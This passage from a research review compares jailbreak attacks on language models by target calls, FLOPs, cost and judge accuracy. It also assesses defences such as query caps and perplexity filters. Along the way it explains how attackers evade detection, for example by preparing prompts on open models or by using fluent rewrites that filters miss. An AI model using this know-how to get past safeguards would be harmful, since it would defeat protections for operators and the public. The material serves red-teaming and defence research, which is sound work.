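The template attacks appear to take little effort because someone had already written the templates. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single CodeAttack template broke 62% of the requests with one call each, a rate that PAIR and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to match. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the work of writing templates and the length and price of each query.

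### The ranking depends on the budget

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, a guided search, had an ASR of 60.5% after five target calls per request, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which uses random variation. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. A tester's recommendation would therefore have depended on how many calls they made.

The final gap is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. But the same change of order appears in the JailbreakBench results, averaged over the five targets:

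| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The choice of target model matters at least as much. With 100 calls on HarmBench, TAP beat Best-of-N by about 30 percentage points on GPT-4o but lost to it by almost 50 points on gpt-oss-120b. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which tested 30 attacks under one setup, whether many independent variations or a feedback-guided search worked better also depended on the target.

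Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The template attack DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies each. When both were limited to five replies per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. However, the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the budget was not the only change.

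### How far the judge can be trusted

Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is measured accurately. Giving each attack the same number of queries helps make the quantities comparable, but the accuracy of the measurements depends on the judge.

In Meta's own tests, reported in NVIDIA's model card for Llama Guard 4, the classifier caught 69% of harmful English outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. If it also wrongly flagged 11% of failed attacks, nearly any attack would appear to succeed within 100 calls. But AutoDAN made about 18,600 calls to gpt-oss-120b and was credited with only 22 successes, so the classifier must have labelled almost all the failures correctly. Errors are more likely when an attack has altered the request so much that the model answers a different question.

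Missed successes may be the bigger problem for TAP. On gpt-oss-20b, TAP scored 56% in 100 calls with Llama Guard 4 as judge, but 60% in 20 calls in a later test on the same requests with GPT-4o as judge. Changing the judge thus made more difference than 80 extra calls, which weakens any close comparison between TAP and Best-of-N.

Nguyen and colleagues show that judges can disagree widely. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only looked for the usual refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 replies they examined from Vicuna-7B, 31 only translated the request back into English.

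The same team sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. The phrase check gave an ASR of 100%, a trained classifier 80% and the language model 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and put the ASR at about 42%. With a single try per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges, so repetition does work without any jailbreak, but the phrase check more than doubled its apparent effect.

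### Work that the defender cannot see

ReNeLLM needs so few target calls because its helper does much of the searching. After each rewrite, a filter checks whether the text still expresses the harmful request. If it doesn't, the helper tries again, up to ten times, before the target receives anything.

He and colleagues measured this trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench requests. For each attack, they found the smallest target-call budget at which it reached a given ASR, and the average number of attacker calls per request at that budget.

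| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% ASR | Attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% ASR | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | 4 | 30.34 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | 89 | 58.53 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | 82 | 19.97 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | not reached | – |

PAIR makes fewer attacker calls than its target-call budget because it stops early on easy requests. No attack used both the fewest attacker calls and the fewest target calls. ReNeLLM used more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR to reach 60%, and the count excludes the filter's work.

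This is usually a good trade for an attacker who wants to avoid attention, because a helper model with seven billion parameters can run cheaply on the attacker's own hardware, where the defender can't see it. ReNeLLM therefore looks like a precision attack to the company that runs the target.

The trade also limits what a defender can achieve by restricting queries. In the JailbreakBench results, a cap of five calls per request would have held Best-of-N to a 27.2% success rate, but ReNeLLM would still have reached 83.8%. A cap works much better against brute force than against an attack that refines its prompts before sending them to the target. To stop that kind of attack, the defender has to recognise the few prompts that arrive.

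### Newer models and blocked calls

The five targets in the main comparison are open or older models. He and colleagues also tested three newer closed models, with only 20 target calls per request. GPT-4o scored these replies, and only the highest score counted as a success. The test included ReCode, the researchers' own attack, which makes one guided rewrite per target call and adds automatic changes that take little compute.

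| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

ReNeLLM did not repeat its near-perfect record on the newer models, and the public templates did much worse than on the older ones. Best-of-N did worst on average, though 20 tries is a small number for that method. On GPT-5, ReCode succeeded on 85% of the requests with an average of 7.19 target calls and as many attacker calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% with 26.02 attacker calls. The newer models resisted the older attacks fairly well but were much weaker against a new combination of known techniques.

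Nobody closed an account during these tests. In the ReCode run against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service explicitly blocked 40.4% of 1,580 calls, or about 638. The program counted each blocked call as a failed try and continued. A company that suspended accounts after, say, 20 blocked calls would have stopped this run early, so the 46% success rate is for an attacker whose account stays open. The tests by He and colleagues also left out attacks that spread over several turns of a conversation.

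### Why feedback saves queries

TAP and PAIR use the target's replies to choose what to try next, and information theory gives a rough estimate of how many queries this can save. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate prompts, and exactly one works, with each equally likely to be the one. A blind try succeeds with probability e = 0.001, so an attacker who picks at random each time needs 1/e = 1,000 queries on average.

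Finding the right candidate among 1,000 takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits of information. One bit is what a yes-or-no answer provides when both answers are equally likely. If each reply provides I bits about which candidate works, the attacker needs about

N ≈ log2(1/e) / I

queries. With I = 0.1, that is about 100 instead of 1,000. If the blind chance were half as large, random search would take another 1,000 queries on average, but the guided search would take only 10 more.

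A bare refusal provides much less than 0.1 bits. At the start of the search, it rules out only one candidate in 1,000, which provides about 0.0014 bits. To learn faster, the attacker needs replies that also show which other candidates are more promising.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive lower limits of this kind. They call the unknown that the attacker wants to identify T and the information visible in a reply Z. I(Z;T) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Z provides about T. If T has K equally likely values and the attacker accepts a probability ε of ending up with the wrong one, then

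N ≥ [(1 − ε) × log2(K) − 1] / I(Z;T)

For K = 1,000, I = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, even the best possible attacker needs at least about 80 queries, and a real one may need far more. This version of the bound assumes that T stays fixed and that the replies are independent and identically distributed given T.

Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula, N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I, is simpler. It resembles the formula for the 1,000 candidates, but ε is again the accepted probability of failure, whereas e was the chance that a blind try succeeds. They say it holds even when the attacker adapts each query to earlier replies, if I is the most that any single query can reveal. They also state, without a derivation, that an attacker who learns almost nothing from the replies needs about 1/ε queries.

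The main formula fails in at least one case it is meant to cover. If a single reply fully revealed the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the information per reply, I, would be 1 bit and one query would be enough for certainty, but the formula gives ten queries for ε = 0.001. The version with K candidates avoids this problem and is a better model of searching for a jailbreak.

The experiments support the idea that attackers need fewer queries when a model's replies reveal more. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to obtain harmful answers, hidden instructions or text that a model had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. They needed about 100 when they also saw logits, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible.

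For attacks that used the target model's replies, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Simple paraphrasing, which ignores the replies, showed no such pattern. MBZUAI's article about the work, *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), acknowledges that these estimates come from a trained model and are approximate.

A company can therefore make guided attacks harder by hiding logits and reasoning, or by always refusing in the same words. This may explain part of the Fair-ASR results. He and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo did badly on the gpt-oss models because their very uniform refusals gave it little to learn from. TAP also did badly on gpt-oss-120b, while Best-of-N, which ignores refusals, reached 71%. Uniform refusals offer less protection against ReNeLLM because its rewritten prompts have a good chance of working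 on the first call to the target.

### Learning which known jailbreak to use

An attacker can also use feedback to choose among published jailbreaks. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* as a way for non-experts to attack a model. They tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters.

They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. At first, the program is equally likely to pick any of the jailbreaks. For each practice request, it picks one, sends the result to the target and has a judge mark the reply as a success or a failure. The program becomes more likely to pick that jailbreak again after a success and less likely after a failure. It must also keep trying some of the others, because a jailbreak's early success may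 only have been luck.

This combines precision and brute force. Other people used skill to write the jailbreaks, and the program finds the right one by trial and error. The practice set had 9,036 requests, so trying each once took 9,036 calls to the target. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every request would have taken 632,520 calls.

On a separate test set of 1,239 requests, the best bandit methods reached an average ASR of up to 97% with five tries per request. With one try, Thompson sampling beat a random choice of jailbreak by 37 percentage points. It was especially useful where popular jailbreaks failed, such as on gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 49% while a jailbreak that did very well on most other models reached 6%.

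The models complied with about 44% of the test requests without any jailbreak, so the jailbreaks account for only part of the 97%. When Shukla and colleagues limited the program to the ten weakest jailbreaks, several methods still had an ASR of about 50%, which is little better than sending the request unchanged.

The practice also takes 9,036 calls up front. For a single request, trying all 70 jailbreaks takes far fewer calls, 70 at most. Compared with that worst case, five tries save 65 calls per request, so the savings make up for the practice calls only after about 139 requests. The actual number is higher, because someone trying the jailbreaks in turn would stop at the first success.

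A simpler plan would use the same 9,036 calls to test all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keep the best one. Shukla and colleagues searched for an order of requests that would make this plan fail, and found one where it chose a jailbreak with an ASR of 5.1%, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. If the 129 requests were chosen at random, the simpler plan would rarely choose so badly.

The attacker can avoid most of the exposure by practising on a different model. Preferences learned on the open model Gemma-3-12B gave an ASR of 87% on the larger Gemma-3-27B, two points below the result of practising on the larger model itself. The target's operator would then see none of the 9,036 practice calls. The method did much less well on Grok, the one commercial service in the study, where preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave an ASR of 21%. That test was small, and its results varied with the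 model's settings and the time of day.

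## Attacks compared by the computation they use

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attacks in FLOPs to include computation that a count of calls to the target model misses. They ran three kinds of attack on nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and also sent prompts prepared on one model to a tenth model. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 HarmBench requests, with a small Llama model as the judge. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

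### The cost of one step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, it uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

to process L tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a 250-token answer uses 2 × 7 billion × 250 operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs.

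The cheapest of the three attacks uses eight fixed templates from *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails. At each step, a program puts the request into a template picked at random. The step costs one answer from the target and one verdict from the judge:

template step = 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input)

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) adds a helper model that reads the last prompt, the target's reply and the judge's verdict, then writes a new version of the prompt. The attack needs only black-box access, and the helper adds 2 × N(helper) × L(helper's text) to the computation for each step. A larger helper increases the computation per step but may also write better prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) examined how much the helper's capability matters by running PAIR and three similar attacks on more than 600 pairs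 of helper and target.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) requires white-box access. It adds a string of 20 tokens to the request and improves the string by replacing one token at a time. At each step, the program computes a gradient, which estimates how each possible replacement would change the chance that the model begins its reply by agreeing. It then samples 128 of the most promising replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient as three ordinary runs of the model, so the search adds

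(128 + 3) × 2 × N(target) × L(request and string)

to the cost of a template step. If the request and string have 40 tokens together, that is about 73 TFLOPs on a model with 7 billion parameters, or 21 times the cost of the 250-token answer. Many researchers search for much longer. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, which is 128,000 candidates for every string they tested.

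### Risk-compute curves

A risk-compute curve shows how the share of requests an attack has broken rises with the average computation per request. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attack on four requests breaks one at the first step, one at the second and one at the fourth, but never breaks the remaining one. The attack stops working on a request once it succeeds, so easier requests use less computation, and the three it breaks use 10, 20 and 40 TFLOPs.

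| Steps allowed | Share of requests broken | Average TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

The compute needed to reach 50% risk is the average compute per request at the first point where the attack has broken at least half the requests, here 17.5 TFLOPs. The compute used per success is higher, at 35 TFLOPs, because the attack has broken only half the requests.

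The next table shows the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% risk, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets. SFT, DPO and RLVR are successive training stages.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
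| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 17.5 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% risk, and it still broke fewer requests in ten steps. But the absolute amounts are small and would hardly deter anyone who has a suitable graphics processor (GPU). A GCG run over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, depending on the model, or one to three minutes per request. PAIR and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds per request.

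The size of the gap is uncertain because the totals seem to undercount the judge's computation. Based on the paper's figures for the judge's size and input, a single verdict would take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than the total of 22.8 TFLOPs for templates. Including all of the judge's computation would raise the totals for all three attacks and bring them closer together.

### Whether searching is worth the computation

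*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also found that rewriting prompts tends to use computation more efficiently than optimising them mathematically. It compared four families of attack on a common FLOP scale: optimisation, self-refinement (a model revising its own prompts), sampling many prompts and selecting the best, and genetic search. When the attacks started from the same state, rewriting made better progress.

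They fitted the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form,

success ≈ S × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the computation spent, S is the highest success the attack can reach, and C₀ sets how fast it gets there. The attack reaches 63% of its ceiling after C₀ FLOPs and 95% after three times as many. Beyond that point, more computation gains almost nothing, and an attacker would do better to change the method. The power law for Best-of-N has no such ceiling, although the two curves can be hard to tell apart over a short range.

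GCG did better than PAIR in a different test, reported in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which allowed GCG up to 500 steps per request. With no filter on the prompts, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests and PAIR on about 13%, averaged over ten open models. PRS, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for a string of tokens, succeeded on 89%. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, PRS used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs, more than 80 times what GCG had needed to reach 50% risk on Qwen2.5-7B.

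The larger budget probably explains part of the reversal, since ten steps give GCG little time to improve its string. But Boreiko and colleagues also put a safety instruction before every request and used a different judge, and changing the judge alone can reverse the order. When Nguyen and colleagues checked replies only for refusal phrases, PAIR averaged 91% over three models and GCG 66%. With a language model as judge, PAIR fell to 21% and GCG to 27%.

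PAIR is especially sensitive to the judge because its helper can rewrite a harmful request into a harmless one. In their test, Ehghaghi and colleagues gave the judge the rewritten prompt but not the original request. In one success they describe, a request about pirated downloads became a question about sharing open-source software. The target answered it, and the judge counted the answer as a jailbreak. The figure of 38.9 TFLOPs for PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be too low.

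### Model size, training and type of harm

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model from compute-heavy searches but not from templates, which need little compute. However, much of the 20-fold rise follows from the 2NL formula. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. The fall in GCG's ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. The templates' compute rose less because nearly all of it on the smallest model came from the judge, which stayed the same size.

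*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that, across several classification tasks and model families, larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

Later training can also undo earlier protection. Tulu 3 is available in 8-billion-parameter versions from successive stages of training. After general training comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The SFT version resisted all three attacks best. Between SFT and RLVR, the compute that template attacks needed to reach 50% risk fell from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs, and their ASR rose from 50% to 90%. A developer who tests only after SFT would overestimate the safety of the finished model.

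Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training lowered PAIR's ASR from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used natural-language attacks, whereas GCG finds unnatural strings. That may explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why it made GCG more successful.

The protection also varied with the type of harm. Template attacks on the SafeRL model needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. The safety training actually made the model easier to exploit per TFLOP for cybercrime and other illegal activities. The researchers suspect uneven training data, because some kinds of harm have over three times as many examples as others. Misinformation was among the categories where the SafeRL model improved most, but Wang and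 colleagues found it typically easier to elicit than other harms. An average over all requests can therefore hide how little compute an attacker may need for a particular kind of harm.

Most of these patterns also held on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed 482.0 TFLOPs, about 21 times the 23.2 TFLOPs that templates needed. The confirmation is only partly independent because some of the requests come from HarmBench.

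### Preparing an attack on an open model

An attacker can't run GCG directly on a closed model. Attackers usually rely on transfer instead, computing a string on an open model, where the defender can't observe them, and then sending the finished prompt to the closed model. PAIR queries the target at every step, so a monitor that groups similar queries has more queries from the attack to analyze.

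Transfer attacks take little computation but are unreliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. (The paper's setup description lists a Tulu 3 model as the source instead.) The transferred prompts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so further searching on the open model apparently stopped helping against Qwen3-8B. A string optimised for one model may exploit peculiarities that another model does not share.

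The target's safety training also matters. Boreiko and colleagues tried strings computed on Llama-2-7B against three GPT models and three large open models. The strings transferred well to most of these models, but least well to Llama-3.1-405B, which had extensive safety training. They worked much better on Hermes 3, which other developers built from the same base model without safety in mind. The two models have the same size and original training, so this is fairly good evidence that safety training limits transfer.

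### Time and money in a direct comparison

In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers recorded the success, running time and monetary cost of three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 18 HarmBench requests and a budget of 500 iterations. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to increase the model's attention to the added string. GPTFuzzer starts from 25 hand-written templates, has a helper model vary them and keeps the variations that work. PAPILLON uses a similar search but starts without templates and writes new ones for each request.

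| Attack | Requests broken | Running time | Target calls | Helper and judge tokens | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 988,160 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3,788,181 | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | – | – | – |

GPTFuzzer took about 13 minutes and 3 cents in API fees per jailbroken request, while PAPILLON took about 87 minutes and 68 cents. These fees cover only the commercial model that served as helper and, for PAPILLON, as a second judge. The target ran on the researchers' own server. AttnGCG had no API fees, but it needed a GPU with more than 41 gigabytes of memory and took over six hours for its single success.

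GPTFuzzer used less computation than PAPILLON because it tried each new template on all 18 requests, whereas PAPILLON created a new one for each request. A universal jailbreak saves computation in the same way, but on a larger scale.

Martignago and colleagues warn that with so few requests, one more success or failure could change the ranking. That may be true of PAPILLON and AttnGCG, but GPTFuzzer's lead of 15 to 4 is too large to be due to chance. The scoring did favour GPTFuzzer. For each request, the final judge could examine many of GPTFuzzer's successful attempts until it confirmed one, but it saw only PAPILLON's best attempt. The result may also depend on the target model, since GPTFuzzer did far better on the same model than on GPT-4o in the Fair-ASR comparison.

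### What FLOPs leave out

GPTFuzzer's FLOP count and its 47-cent cost exclude the work of writing the 25 templates it started from. If each had taken an hour to write at $40 an hour, they would have cost $1,000. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their own FLOP counts have this problem, since an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak in a table spends zero FLOPs. They reply that developers will probably block published templates in newer models, so such attacks soon lose their value. The evidence partly supports them. The *Jailbroken* templates date from 2023 and still succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, but public templates did much worse on the newest closed models in the Fair-ASR tests. Zero is close to the true cost for an attacker who copies a template that still works, but far too low for one who has to write a new template.

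FLOPs also differ from what a customer pays, because the company running a closed model charges by the token, at a price that need not follow the computation. Even on the attacker's own machine, equal FLOPs can take unequal time, because a GPU can test GCG's 128 candidates in parallel but has to write an answer one token at a time. Ehghaghi and colleagues list memory, latency and parallelism among the things their measure leaves out.

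They argue that no unit other than FLOPs covers such different attacks. A gradient step, a helper's rewrite and a target's answer have little in common except that they all require computation. Counting steps makes GCG and the templates look equal and hides the large difference in computation. This is a good reason to report FLOPs alongside the number of target calls. GPTFuzzer's run cost 47 cents, but a company hosting the target would have received 9,000 queries at about 48 a minute.

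## Perplexity filters: spotting unusual text in one prompt

The strings that GCG computes look like gibberish, and so do many of the scrambled prompts in a Best-of-N attack. A defender can catch such prompts by measuring how much the text differs from ordinary writing, usually with a measure called perplexity. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. It is stateless and needs only a small language model to run.

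### How to calculate perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear. For a text of n tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)]

An unlikely token raises the score because the negative logarithm of its probability is large. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The table shows the calculation for three texts of four tokens each, with invented probabilities.

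| Text | Token probabilities | Average of −log p | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Fluent, with an odd last token | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.0001 | 3.00 | 20 |
| Four odd tokens | 0.0001 each | 9.21 | 10,000 |

GCG produces text like the last row because it picks each token for its effect on the target's reply, and its search doesn't reward readability. People and language models mostly write words that are likely to follow each other, so their prose gets low perplexity scores.

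Perplexity depends much more on a text's form than on its meaning. For example, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, a 2024 paper, scored short sentences with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "This film is good" had a perplexity of 137, and "This film is bad" had 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raised the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045.

### The first tests

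Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to produce 1,407 prompts on the open model Vicuna-7B, which took 50 hours on one GPU. They measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some that still contained the meaningless string the search starts from.

The comparison prompts were 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public datasets. A simple threshold worked poorly because some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These high-scoring ordinary prompts were often single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. The published results imply that a threshold of 400 wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary prompts in the test set. A threshold of 1,000 flagged fewer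 of them but missed more attacks.

GCG prompts are long because the attack adds its string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG strings in the test set, and the published results imply about one false positive among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

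Each GCG prompt took about two minutes of GPU time. If only 4 in 359 get past the classifier, an attacker who doesn't change the method needs more than three hours of GPU time for each one that gets through, and some of those won't jailbreak the target. But the low false positive rate may not hold in real use, because the ordinary test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

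In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two filters that used perplexity alone. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored each stretch of ten tokens separately so that a short strange passage would stand out. They set both thresholds just high enough to pass every request in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, before any jailbreak was added. On five open models, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of GCG prompts, and the ten-token filter missed none.

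Both filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the ten-token filter 8.9%. The ten-token filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. At that filter's average rate, a customer who sent 20 prompts a day would have nearly two blocked. AdvBench requests are short and plainly worded, which probably made the thresholds too strict for more varied writing.

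Jain and colleagues thought rejecting so many prompts was untenable. They suggested using a flag to trigger further checks, or as one piece of evidence in a wider effort to identify malicious users.

### Whether a filter makes optimisation more expensive

The same researchers argued that a filter can be worthwhile even if an attacker could eventually beat it, as long as beating it takes much more computation. The GCG attack in their tests was already allowed 513,000 model evaluations. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Text is harder to optimise because a program has to swap whole tokens, whereas it can adjust a pixel slightly.

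In a test of this argument, the attacker had full knowledge of the filter and searched for strings that had low perplexity and also jailbroke the model. When nearly all the strings passed the whole-prompt filter, only 20% passed the ten-token filter, and pushing the search further towards fluent text made the attack useless. At that 20% pass rate, the attacker has to produce about five times as many strings to get the same number through, and each is less likely to work than an ordinary GCG string.

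Jain and colleagues limited this conclusion to the search methods available in 2023. A defence that stops a fixed or weak attack may still fail against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them with an ASR above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

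### A limit based on pairs of tokens

Perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, and it is hard to tell why a model gives a particular text a high score. Boreiko and colleagues therefore replaced the language model with a table that counts short sequences of tokens, called N-grams, in a trillion tokens of text. For pairs of tokens (N = 2), if "thank" occurs 1,000 times and "you" follows it 800 times, "you" has a probability of 0.8 after "thank". The formula for perplexity stays the same, but anyone can look up which pairs raised a prompt's perplexity above the limit.

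They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. At that rate, a customer who sends 20 prompts a day would have one blocked about every 50 days.

To compare attacks, the researchers adapted each one to stay within this limit and counted the FLOPs it used. Success rates against modern safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but the adapted optimisation attacks still clearly outperformed those in which a language model rewrites the prompt. This weakens the hope from 2023 that optimisers could not produce text that passes a filter, at least when the limit is loose enough to let nearly all customers' prompts through.

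A perplexity limit can still make the search less efficient. At each step, GCG has to reject any candidates that exceed the limit, even the most promising ones, so it may need more steps, and therefore more FLOPs, to make the same progress.

A tighter limit would make attacks even harder but would also block more customers. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks relied on token pairs rare or absent in ordinary text, including some typical of code or Reddit posts. A filter that blocked every rare pair would therefore often block programmers.

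### Why fluent jailbreaks pass

Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose, such as a fictional scene or a role for the model to play. Their perplexity is as low as that of harmless prose, so no threshold can separate the two.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) confirmed this on recent models. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records are the same 100 prompts counted once for each combination of model and threshold.

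The average ASR was 13.3% without a defence and 11.5% with the filter. Since the filter blocked nothing, this difference must come from ordinary variation between runs. The models' own training mattered far more, as four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Pratap and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, so their results give no false positive rate.

Automated attacks can produce fluent text too. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared GCG with their own attack, LIAR, on 104 AdvBench requests. The table gives averages over six open models.

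| | GCG | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 1 minute | 37 seconds |
| Time to produce one prompt | 15 minutes | 0.078 seconds |
| ASR with 1 prompt | 86.4% | 32.7% |
| ASR with 10 prompts | – | 60.0% |
| ASR with 100 prompts | – | 79.5% |
| Average perplexity of the added text | 94,619 | 2.1 |

A single GCG prompt is much more likely to work than a single LIAR prompt, but LIAR can produce 100 prompts in about eight seconds, and more than 11,000 in the time GCG takes to produce one. A perplexity filter would block nearly all the GCG prompts and should let nearly all the LIAR prompts through.

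LIAR was less successful on some larger models. With 100 prompts per request, it reached 96.2% on Llama 3.3 70B, 58.7% on GPT-4.1-mini and 36.5% on GPT-4.1. All these rates may be too high, because the researchers judged success by keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens of each reply. A reply could count as a success even if the model began by agreeing and then wrote nothing harmful, or answered a question that the added text had changed.

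Beetham and colleagues classify prompts from Best-of-N and GCG as high in perplexity, and prompts from PAIR and TAP as low. A perplexity filter therefore affects some brute-force attacks, such as Best-of-N, and some computation-heavy ones, such as GCG, but misses fluent attacks of both kinds. An attacker who switches from GCG to LIAR saves computation but has to send the target up to 100 queries, where GCG might need one or two. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that strict rate limits can make LIAR impractical.

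### Code, ciphers and other languages

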